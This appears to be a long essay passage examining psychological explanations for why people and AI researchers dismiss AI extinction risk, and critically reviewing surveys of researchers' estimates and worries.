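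Most of these explanations come from research on other subjects. Psychologists found the biases by asking people about letters of the alphabet, pollution figures and essays on America, and campaigners later applied the results to AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies four of these biases to messages about AI. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists more than a dozen causes of dismissal but tests none. Direct evidence about AI is more limited, and includes a small survey of experts and some researchers' remarks about themselves. Experiments on human extinction are closer to the subject than the original bias studies, but they asked about extinction from any cause.

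### Missing examples, films and personal experience

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appeared more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people picked first place for most of the five.

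Nobody can recall an example of AI wiping out humanity. PauseAI adds that people can recall many failed predictions of the end of the world, since every past one has been wrong. People who judge likelihood by the examples they can recall will therefore put the chance of extinction near zero, whatever the real chance is. The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to count one that came true.

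Films make this explanation harder to apply. Millions of people can picture an AI takeover in detail because they have seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. By Tversky and Kahneman's reasoning, that should make a takeover seem more likely to them, but those who blame science fiction for dismissal claim it makes a takeover seem less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues think the films help audiences imagine a loss of control but leave them feeling it belongs with superhero villains. PauseAI suggests that people have learned to expect a happy ending in which the hero outwits a supposedly smarter machine.

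Either effect is possible, and both may occur in the same person. But if a vivid image can explain both fear and the lack of it, availability predicts neither until someone measures what people have in mind and how real they think it is. Even some experts associate superintelligence with fiction. The 2014 essay had to argue against the association, and Michael I. Jordan still calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. That doesn't show that films caused his opinion, since he also has technical reasons, and "science fiction" may just be his name for an idea he had already rejected.

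Another proposed cause is that the danger has no connection with people's own lives. The usual evidence is the self-reference effect, which Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker reported in 1977. They showed people 40 adjectives and asked one of four questions about each: how big the letters were, what it rhymed with, what it meant, or whether it described the participant. In a surprise test afterwards, people remembered more words from the last question than from any other.

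Trippenbach and colleagues cite this result to support the claim that people don't engage easily with dangers they can't relate to their own experience. The claim is plausible, but the experiment tested memory for adjectives, not worry or willingness to act. It is also unclear what counts as personal reference, since human extinction would kill everyone who hears the warning, along with their children. The relevant difference is probably that Halima, the pharmacist, deals with hospital waiting lists every week and has never encountered a dangerous machine.

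### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) recount that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

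Wagenaar and Timmers later expressed the error as a formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If a quantity grows as y = e^(bx), where x is the number of years, it multiplies by e^b every year. People's guesses fitted a smaller multiplier, α × e^(βb), with α at 1 or slightly above and β usually below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so the true multiplier is 2.72. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people's multiplier is only 1.22, which takes the index from 148 to about 400 in five years. Seeing more of the series did not improve their guesses.

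An epidemic shows how the error builds up. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asked people about a country with 974 infections that double every eight days. Compare that with a forecaster who sees 974 new cases in the first eight days and expects 974 more in every eight days that follow:

| Day | Cases if they double every 8 days | Cases if 974 are added every 8 days |
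|---|---|---|
| 0 | 974 | 974 |
| 8 | 1,948 | 1,948 |
| 16 | 3,896 | 2,922 |
| 40 | 31,168 | 5,844 |
| 80 | 997,376 | 10,714 |

The two forecasts agree on day 8, but by day 80 the second is almost a hundred times too low. On day 40, halfway through, the country has had only 3% of the million cases. Half of the million arrive in the last eight days, so anyone who waits until the problem looks large has very little time left.

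People underestimated exponential growth during a real epidemic in March 2020. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Correcting this error increased support for social distancing. The scale of a graph also affects how well people predict growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted how epidemic curves would continue. They guessed far too low on ordinary graphs but came close on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the number by the same amount.

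Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same bias makes forecasts such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, because readers don't grasp how quickly gains would compound in a machine that improves its own design. The analogy has two gaps. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave their participants the figures, whereas most people have never seen a series of figures for AI capability to extrapolate from. The experimenters also knew that their series was exponential because they had constructed it, whereas sceptics dispute, among other things, whether AI will keep improving at a compounding rate. LeCun thinks language models will run out of room to improve, much as epidemics slow down when they run out of people to infect, and although he may be wrong, his view doesn't rest on an arithmetical mistake.

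The bias toward projecting the recent past forward in a straight line fits AI researchers' own history better. The AAAI panel of 2009 was reassured by the field's disappointing pace, and according to Selman many researchers became concerned once the pace picked up. People with this bias would behave that way, but so would people who sensibly waited for evidence, and we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

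### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against the thought of their own death by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then trigger these defences, so most of the public will dismiss it.

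Much of the theory's support came from experiments like one that Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994. Some American participants reflected on their own death, and others did not. Everyone then read one essay in favour of the United States and one against it. Those who had thought about death more strongly preferred the writer of the favourable essay, which psychologists call the mortality-salience effect. A 2010 review pooled the published experiments and found an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

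In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) tried to repeat the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. They chose it because they expected it to replicate, and they wanted to test whether advice from the original researchers helps. About half of the laboratories designed their own version, and the rest followed a procedure developed with several of those researchers. Neither group found the effect. The pooled estimate was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, which includes zero and is far below 0.82.

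Klein and colleagues cautioned that the effect might still be real. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, when Americans may have read essays about America in an unusual frame of mind. At least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. But *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported further failures to replicate the effect, so the timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

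*Registered Replication Report*, with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed another part of the theory, that a reminder of death makes death-related thoughts come to mind more easily, especially straight afterwards. It remains in doubt whether people then respond to those thoughts by defending their view of the world.

Terror management theory's explanation of dismissal depends on its prediction that reminders of death harden people's opinions. Even if that effect were well established, it wouldn't clearly predict dismissal, because some people are already alarmed about AI. People who see technology companies as reckless, for example, would defend their worldview by becoming more worried. Many people do dislike thinking about death, and that may be enough to make them change the subject, but this is an everyday observation to which the theory currently adds little.

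### How people judge extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only a war that kills everyone would prevent all future generations from existing.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess about other people. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers changed the question for four of the five groups, and ran the same test on 855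 Americans. The table gives the share who saw the greater difference between 80% and 100% of people dying, and therefore thought extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a prompt to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
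| People die, but if humanity survives, its future is far better than today | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate deaths and suffering, and that by this measure killing 80% of people is nearly as bad as killing everyone. The zebra and sterility versions of the question weaken that focus, and the share of people who judge extinction uniquely bad rises, although in the American sample the rise for sterility was too small to rule out chance. The prompt about the long term raises the share further.

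In a separate American sample of 183, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they rated work to prevent it as somewhat more important to fund than education or health care. But most participants didn't see extinction as uniquely bad, which is the usual argument for giving a small risk of it top priority. It isn't clear that they were mistaken, since someone who believes that people who never exist lose nothing can understand Parfit and still disagree with him. The prompt changed some answers, so some people evidently hadn't thought about the future until the researchers mentioned it, but half of the British participants who read the prompt still put the greater difference where Parfit had expected most people to put it.

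A newer series of studies examined how likely people think human extinction is and how much priority they give to preventing it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while the median in a Chinese sample was 15%. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, the median American answered 30% and the median Chinese participant 40%. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet when an earlier American sample judged the issue by itself, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority.

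Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 Americans to consider first how likely a disaster threatening one city of a million people would have to be to count as a top priority. This made the scale of human extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for making extinction a top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. When participants had to divide resources between extinction and five everyday issues, however, their answers barely changed. In another experiment, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The lesson didn't change people's priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

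The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their figures give some reason for doubt. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. Both groups were Americans from the same recruitment website. Only the first had just read a scenario in which everyone on Earth dies, so the wording may have changed people's priorities more than either lesson did. None of these studies covered AI on its own, and people may think differently about a danger that particular companies are building.

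### Calm faces in a smoky room

In 1968 the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who noticed the smoke and carried on writing, only one in ten reported it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as students who sat alone, at least one of the three would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

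The students who stayed put had decided that the smoke was steam, or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley argued that people who aren't sure whether something is an emergency look at how others react while trying to appear calm themselves, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false, but an alarm tells everyone at once that it is acceptable to leave. He expected no event to do this for artificial general intelligence. He expected experts to keep disagreeing until very late about how far away it was, and a worried person to look foolish at every stage. Even the people doing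 the work may not know how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Yudkowsky concluded that people should not wait for an alarm.

In "Beyond fire alarms" (2021), Katja Grace, founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, criticised the comparison. She doubted that fear of embarrassment explained as much as Yudkowsky thought. A student who sees two people ignore smoke could reasonably infer that it is harmless, because they may know that it is. Real fire alarms also do more than reduce embarrassment, and people often respond to dangers without an alarm, as evidence and discussion build up. She thought it more useful to help groups discuss uncertain risks well than to divide time into before and after an alarm.

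Grace is right that the experiment can't separate embarrassment from inference, since both predict that a student will stay seated when his companions are calm. But in the groups of three real participants, nobody knew anything the others didn't. Even if each participant reasoned sensibly from the others' faces, the group still got it wrong, so Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on embarrassment. His claim that no alarm will come is more doubtful. It was a prediction, and it can be checked against what people did after particular warnings and incidents.

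Some evidence suggests that AI researchers were once in a similar situation. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher whom PauseAI quotes, recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". The AAAI panel heard a suggestion that researchers should tell outsiders how comfortable scientists were. If worried researchers kept quiet while comfortable ones spoke, each of them would have overestimated how calm the others were. Someone who hides his worry, as Clune describes, isn't complacent, but his silence may help to make others complacent.

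The comparison is limited because the students had six minutes and knew nothing about the vent, whereas AI researchers have had decades and have argued in public for much of that time. A newcomer can learn more from that open disagreement than the students could from two strangers who stayed silent.

### Money, careers and pride

Yampolskiy attributes AI developers' lack of concern to their salaries, and he mentions one case in which self-interest was fairly plain. After a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers with concerns about how the paper might affect the future development and funding of AI research.

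One survey allows a rough check of whether financial interest leads people to dismiss the risks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts and got 111 replies, about two-thirds from academics and one-sixth from people in industry. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), as we would expect if financial interest encouraged dismissal. But they agreed less that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18), that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off (2.71 against 2.93), and that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). With only about 18 people from industry, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Academics may also depend on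 the industry for grants and future jobs, which would give them a financial interest too.

Field found a clearer pattern in respondents' familiarity with the vocabulary of AI safety, which was lowest among the least concerned. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the standard reply to LeCun's point about drives. This evidence is about AI itself, and it fits the idea that many experts have dismissed the risk without weighing it. But concern could also come first and lead people to read about the subject. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to, who know the vocabulary because they chose to work on the problem. Sceptics can also have good reasons for doubt without knowing their opponents' terms, as most people who reject astrology do.

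Pride may matter more than money to people who have spent their lives on AI. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, asked why he and Geoffrey Hinton hadn't thought about the dangers earlier. He said it was very hard "in terms of your ego" to accept that decades of one's work might be dangerous to humanity, and that he hadn't wanted to think about it too much. Few people in his position have admitted this, and he had nothing obvious to gain by it. But he was explaining an opinion he had given up, and people who change their minds tend to find unflattering reasons for their old beliefs. A researcher who had stopped fearing AI might say just as sincerely that he had been afraid because it made him feel important.

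Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whom Yampolskiy quotes, extends the point to everyone. He suggests that a machine that outperforms people at everything threatens their self-worth, so some may reject the idea even if it is true. Baum was drawing on the finding that people accept unwelcome information more readily after their self-worth has been boosted. Researchers could test his suggestion by boosting people's self-worth, then showing them the case for superintelligence and seeing whether they find it more believable than others do.

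### Doubt as a political tool

In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018), Baum distinguished between intellectual scepticism, which aims to get nearer the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. He thought that most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest, though some of it might already be politicised. He worried that if superintelligence ever looked likely to bring regulation, large companies would have a strong financial reason to play down the danger.

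Baum based this on the history of tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming. Tobacco companies only had to persuade people that the safety of cigarettes was still an open question, because a government that is waiting for certainty doesn't regulate. He expected the method to work even better for superintelligence. The machine doesn't exist yet, so nobody can count the disasters it causes the way doctors counted lung cancers. Companies also wouldn't have to invent sceptics, because many respected ones were already saying in good faith what the companies would want people to hear.

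Baum showed that companies would have a motive and an opportunity to promote scepticism about superintelligence. He didn't show that any had done so, and events since then fit his forecast only in part. He didn't foresee that several leading AI companies would warn of catastrophe themselves, or that sceptics such as LeCun would accuse them of using fear as a political tool. A company can still warn about superintelligence in general while opposing a particular bill. Lobbyists may also quote sincere sceptics, but that doesn't affect whether the sceptics' arguments, such as Ng's about Mars, are sound.

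### When the same causes inflate fear

Each of these causes can make people more afraid as well as less. Trippenbach and colleagues give an example, though they don't intend it as a criticism of the approach. The availability heuristic is supposed to make people too calm about extinction, but they say it also leads people to think deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with a chatbot, are more common than they may be. They then recommend raising concern with vivid stories of present-day harm, which rely on the same bias.

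Detailed scenarios have a similar effect. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first. A month-by-month story of how AI takes over can persuade readers in the same way. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has only about a one-in-three chance of coming true. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of ifs, and that the failure of any one would prevent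 the disaster. This is a good objection to a particular story, but it is weaker against the general worry, because disaster could come by many routes, and their chances add up.

The social causes, too, can push people toward alarm as well as dismissal. Someone who lives and works among people who expect catastrophe may take their alarm as evidence, just as the students in the smoky room took each other's calm as evidence. Safety researchers and campaigners have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend on the danger being real. Yampolskiy lists conflicts of interest only among the people who build AI. By the same standard, his own opinion should count for less, since he made his name by warning about AI.

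The cause of a belief does not show whether it is false. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and explaining why he believes it, without first showing that he is wrong. Even if vanity led LeCun to doubt that language models will reach superintelligence, he could still be right.

The cause of an opinion matters when people treat the opinion as evidence, as most people have to on a technical subject. If Bengio was calm for years because he didn't want to think about the danger, outsiders could learn almost nothing from his calm about how large the danger was, since he would have been calm either way. The same would be true of a campaigner who would have been alarmed either way. In both cases, knowing the cause is a reason to set the opinion aside and look at the arguments, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

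If a bias keeps people unconcerned, correcting it should change what they think or want. Support for distancing rose when researchers corrected people's estimates of coronavirus growth, but people's priorities stayed almost the same when Coleman and colleagues made the scale of extinction more obvious. To run a comparable experiment on AI, researchers could show people a measure of its progress on a logarithmic scale, ask when they expect superintelligence, and then ask them to rank it as a priority against hospitals and schools.

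## What surveys of AI researchers show

Jeff Clune recalled that worried researchers kept quiet, so outsiders can't judge the mood of the field by who speaks up. Surveys have reached hundreds or thousands of researchers at once, but their results look contradictory. In one 2024 survey, half of the researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In another from the same year, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

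### One poll and two headlines

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows are researchers the AAAI honours for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question quoted the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence ("much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field") and asked when people would achieve it. Of the 80 Fellows who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

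Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline to the effect that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the 92.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" or "never" could hardly feel threatened.

Stuart Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", did see a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. They said that by his logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that the same answers would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", because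 that many had expected it at some point. That headline would also have overstated the answers, since people can expect something and still think it could be prevented.

Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's own evidence, a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller and reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But an outcome can be bad on balance without being an existential catastrophe, so the combined figure doesn't show how many of them feared a catastrophe. Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

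Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by his data. Nobody had disputed the 80 answers, but Etzioni was wrong to treat estimates of when superintelligence would arrive as opinions about how dangerous it would be.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's AI Impacts asked AI researchers directly about the danger in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost identical questions. It ran the newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by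 mistake.

In the main question on extinction, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. These figures cover both extinction and disempowerment that people could survive.

AI Impacts gives some respondents a slightly different version of the question. Across all versions, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. But there was no consensus. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile answer was 1%, so at least a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less.

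The table shows how the answers have changed. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 extinction figure comes from a differently worded question, about an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

| Survey | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | Median chance of extinction or similar |
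|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The doubling of the median in the last row overstates the change in opinion, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few give answers such as 7%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, so a small change in opinion can double it.

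The 2023 answers were also inconsistent. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind gave a median probability of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and they gave a median of 10%, even though this is only one of the ways it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland when they judged a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that included it.

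Wording made an even bigger difference to the dates. In the newest survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see why the second date is 56 years later. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites that gap as a reason for caution about expert surveys in general.

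A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median probability of only 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machine intelligence. Because the answers are this sensitive to wording, 10% is not a measurement of the danger. But the surveys do show that some people in the field take it seriously. Grace told TIME that without the surveys, people might have been more wrong about researchers' opinions, because the loudest five people on Twitter give quite a different picture. If worried researchers once stayed silent because everyone around them looked calm, an anonymous survey was a good way for them to learn how many others were worried.

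### The 3% finding

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had recently published papers on AI, which a team at University College London ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers, which the team sorted into about 50 categories, placing some in two or three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

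The team described its survey for Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Nature covered the finding on 21 April 2026, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. Both titles are a new form of Etzioni's mistake, because the team asked researchers for their single greatest worry, and a person who names deepfakes may also worry about extinction.

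Malicious use was the most common worry, but only narrowly. It appeared in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these account for at most 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use alone. But a fair comparison would also combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together appeared in nearly 25% of answers. However one groups the answers, more of them concern what people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. Only 1.4% of answers contained no worry about AI.

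Imagine 100 researchers who answer both surveys just as the two samples did. Fifty-one give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and three name existential risk as their main worry. Suppose that those three are among the 51:

| | Main worry is existential risk | Main worry is something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 10% or more | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Chance below 10% | 0 | 49 | 49 |
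| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Forty-eight of the 100 think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe but name something else as their main worry. If we use the broader count of 12 instead of three, the number is still at least 39. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so the real overlap is unknown, but the two results are compatible.

The 48 resemble Halima, the pharmacist who believes in the risk but talks about hospital waiting lists. Asked what worries her, one of them might naturally name misinformation because she sees it every day, while extinction probably won't happen and might be decades away if it does. But if she really means her 10%, it is hard to see how misinformation could be the greater problem. Either she doesn't quite believe that number or her worries don't follow her beliefs, and neither survey can show which.

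AI Impacts found a similar ranking within its own sample. In December 2024, 83% of its respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents gave a median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment.

Experts also spread their choices widely when they can name more than one worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 risk areas that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each area. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities. The five-year limit discouraged experts from choosing risks they expected after 2030.

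In the UCL survey, researchers' chief worries about AI varied somewhat with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it was, and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype.

Both large surveys are now old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that UCL's came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it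 somewhat plausible. Only 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away, compared with two-thirds of Etzioni's respondents. Most still thought the major risks would come from how people use AI and from its effects on society. The sample is too small to establish a trend, and Etzioni's respondents were AAAI Fellows, a more senior group, but the results suggest that researchers' expected date for superintelligence has changed much more than their ranking of the risks.

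### Disputes over wording, silence and money

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys object first to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey took the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and that some questions made respondents assume someone would build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace answered that whether researchers believe in existential risk is important enough to deserve at least one survey.

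Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on "extremely bad" outcomes but not to the one that produced the 10% figure. That question is only about future AI advances, so anyone who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible can answer zero. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because one researcher who says 10% may be thinking of an engineered virus and another of a machine takeover, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

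O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals their uncertainty. But asking an open question about their main worry also steers them, because they may name whatever is in the news instead of extinction. A probability question raises extinction with people who might never have mentioned it. An ideal survey would ask the open question first and then ask the same people for a probability.

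Low response rates are a more serious problem. In December 2024, about 760 researchers gave a figure of 10% or more, only 4% of the people AI Impacts wrote to. In principle, nearly everyone who didn't respond could think the danger negligible. The UCL survey has the same problem. Its published response rate of 7.6% counts every survey that someone started, but the 4,260 respondents it analysed are about 4% of those it invited.

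AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, gives several reasons to think that nonresponse hasn't distorted the survey's results much. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50, so people had reasons to take part besides an interest in extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the extinction questions. Her best evidence comes from researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm about AI, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

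That addresses worried people who are eager to take part, but not sceptics like Dietterich who stay away. Grace reports a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions. In 2023 about 85% of the people invited didn't reply, so a tenth of them would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If those people all put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which Grace says is still 5%. The median could therefore stay the same even if a fair number of sceptics didn't reply, although an informal poll is poor evidence of how many there are.

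Other gaps in the sample bias the results in different directions. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of risk. Women also replied less often, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She suspected that most respondents were junior people with less email to answer.

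Still, AI Impacts' method is far better than surveying whoever attends an event. Before a debate at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience nearly the same question. The write-up, whose title begins *Views on AI Existential Risk*, reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023.

The last objection concerns AI Impacts' funding, which has included money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI one of its main concerns. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether it should set the agenda for AI. Grace replies that such funding has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments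 that reduce bias while trying to create it. She has also written a well-known set of counterarguments to the case for AI extinction risk.

Nothing suggests that funders changed the answers. They probably affected which questions researchers got, since few other organisations would pay to ask thousands of people about extinction. UCL's survey was probably influenced in the same way, as it belonged to a British project on giving the public a voice in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that policymakers should work on present risks and talk more with the public, which is roughly what one would expect from such a project.

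### Whether researchers have weighed the risk

A survey has to find out how people arrived at their answers to distinguish complacency from disagreement. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts comes closest. Field found that they fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The second group considered AI safety much more important. Yet 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though both academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards calling those risks overstated. These answers are consistent, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still expect researchers to check for it.

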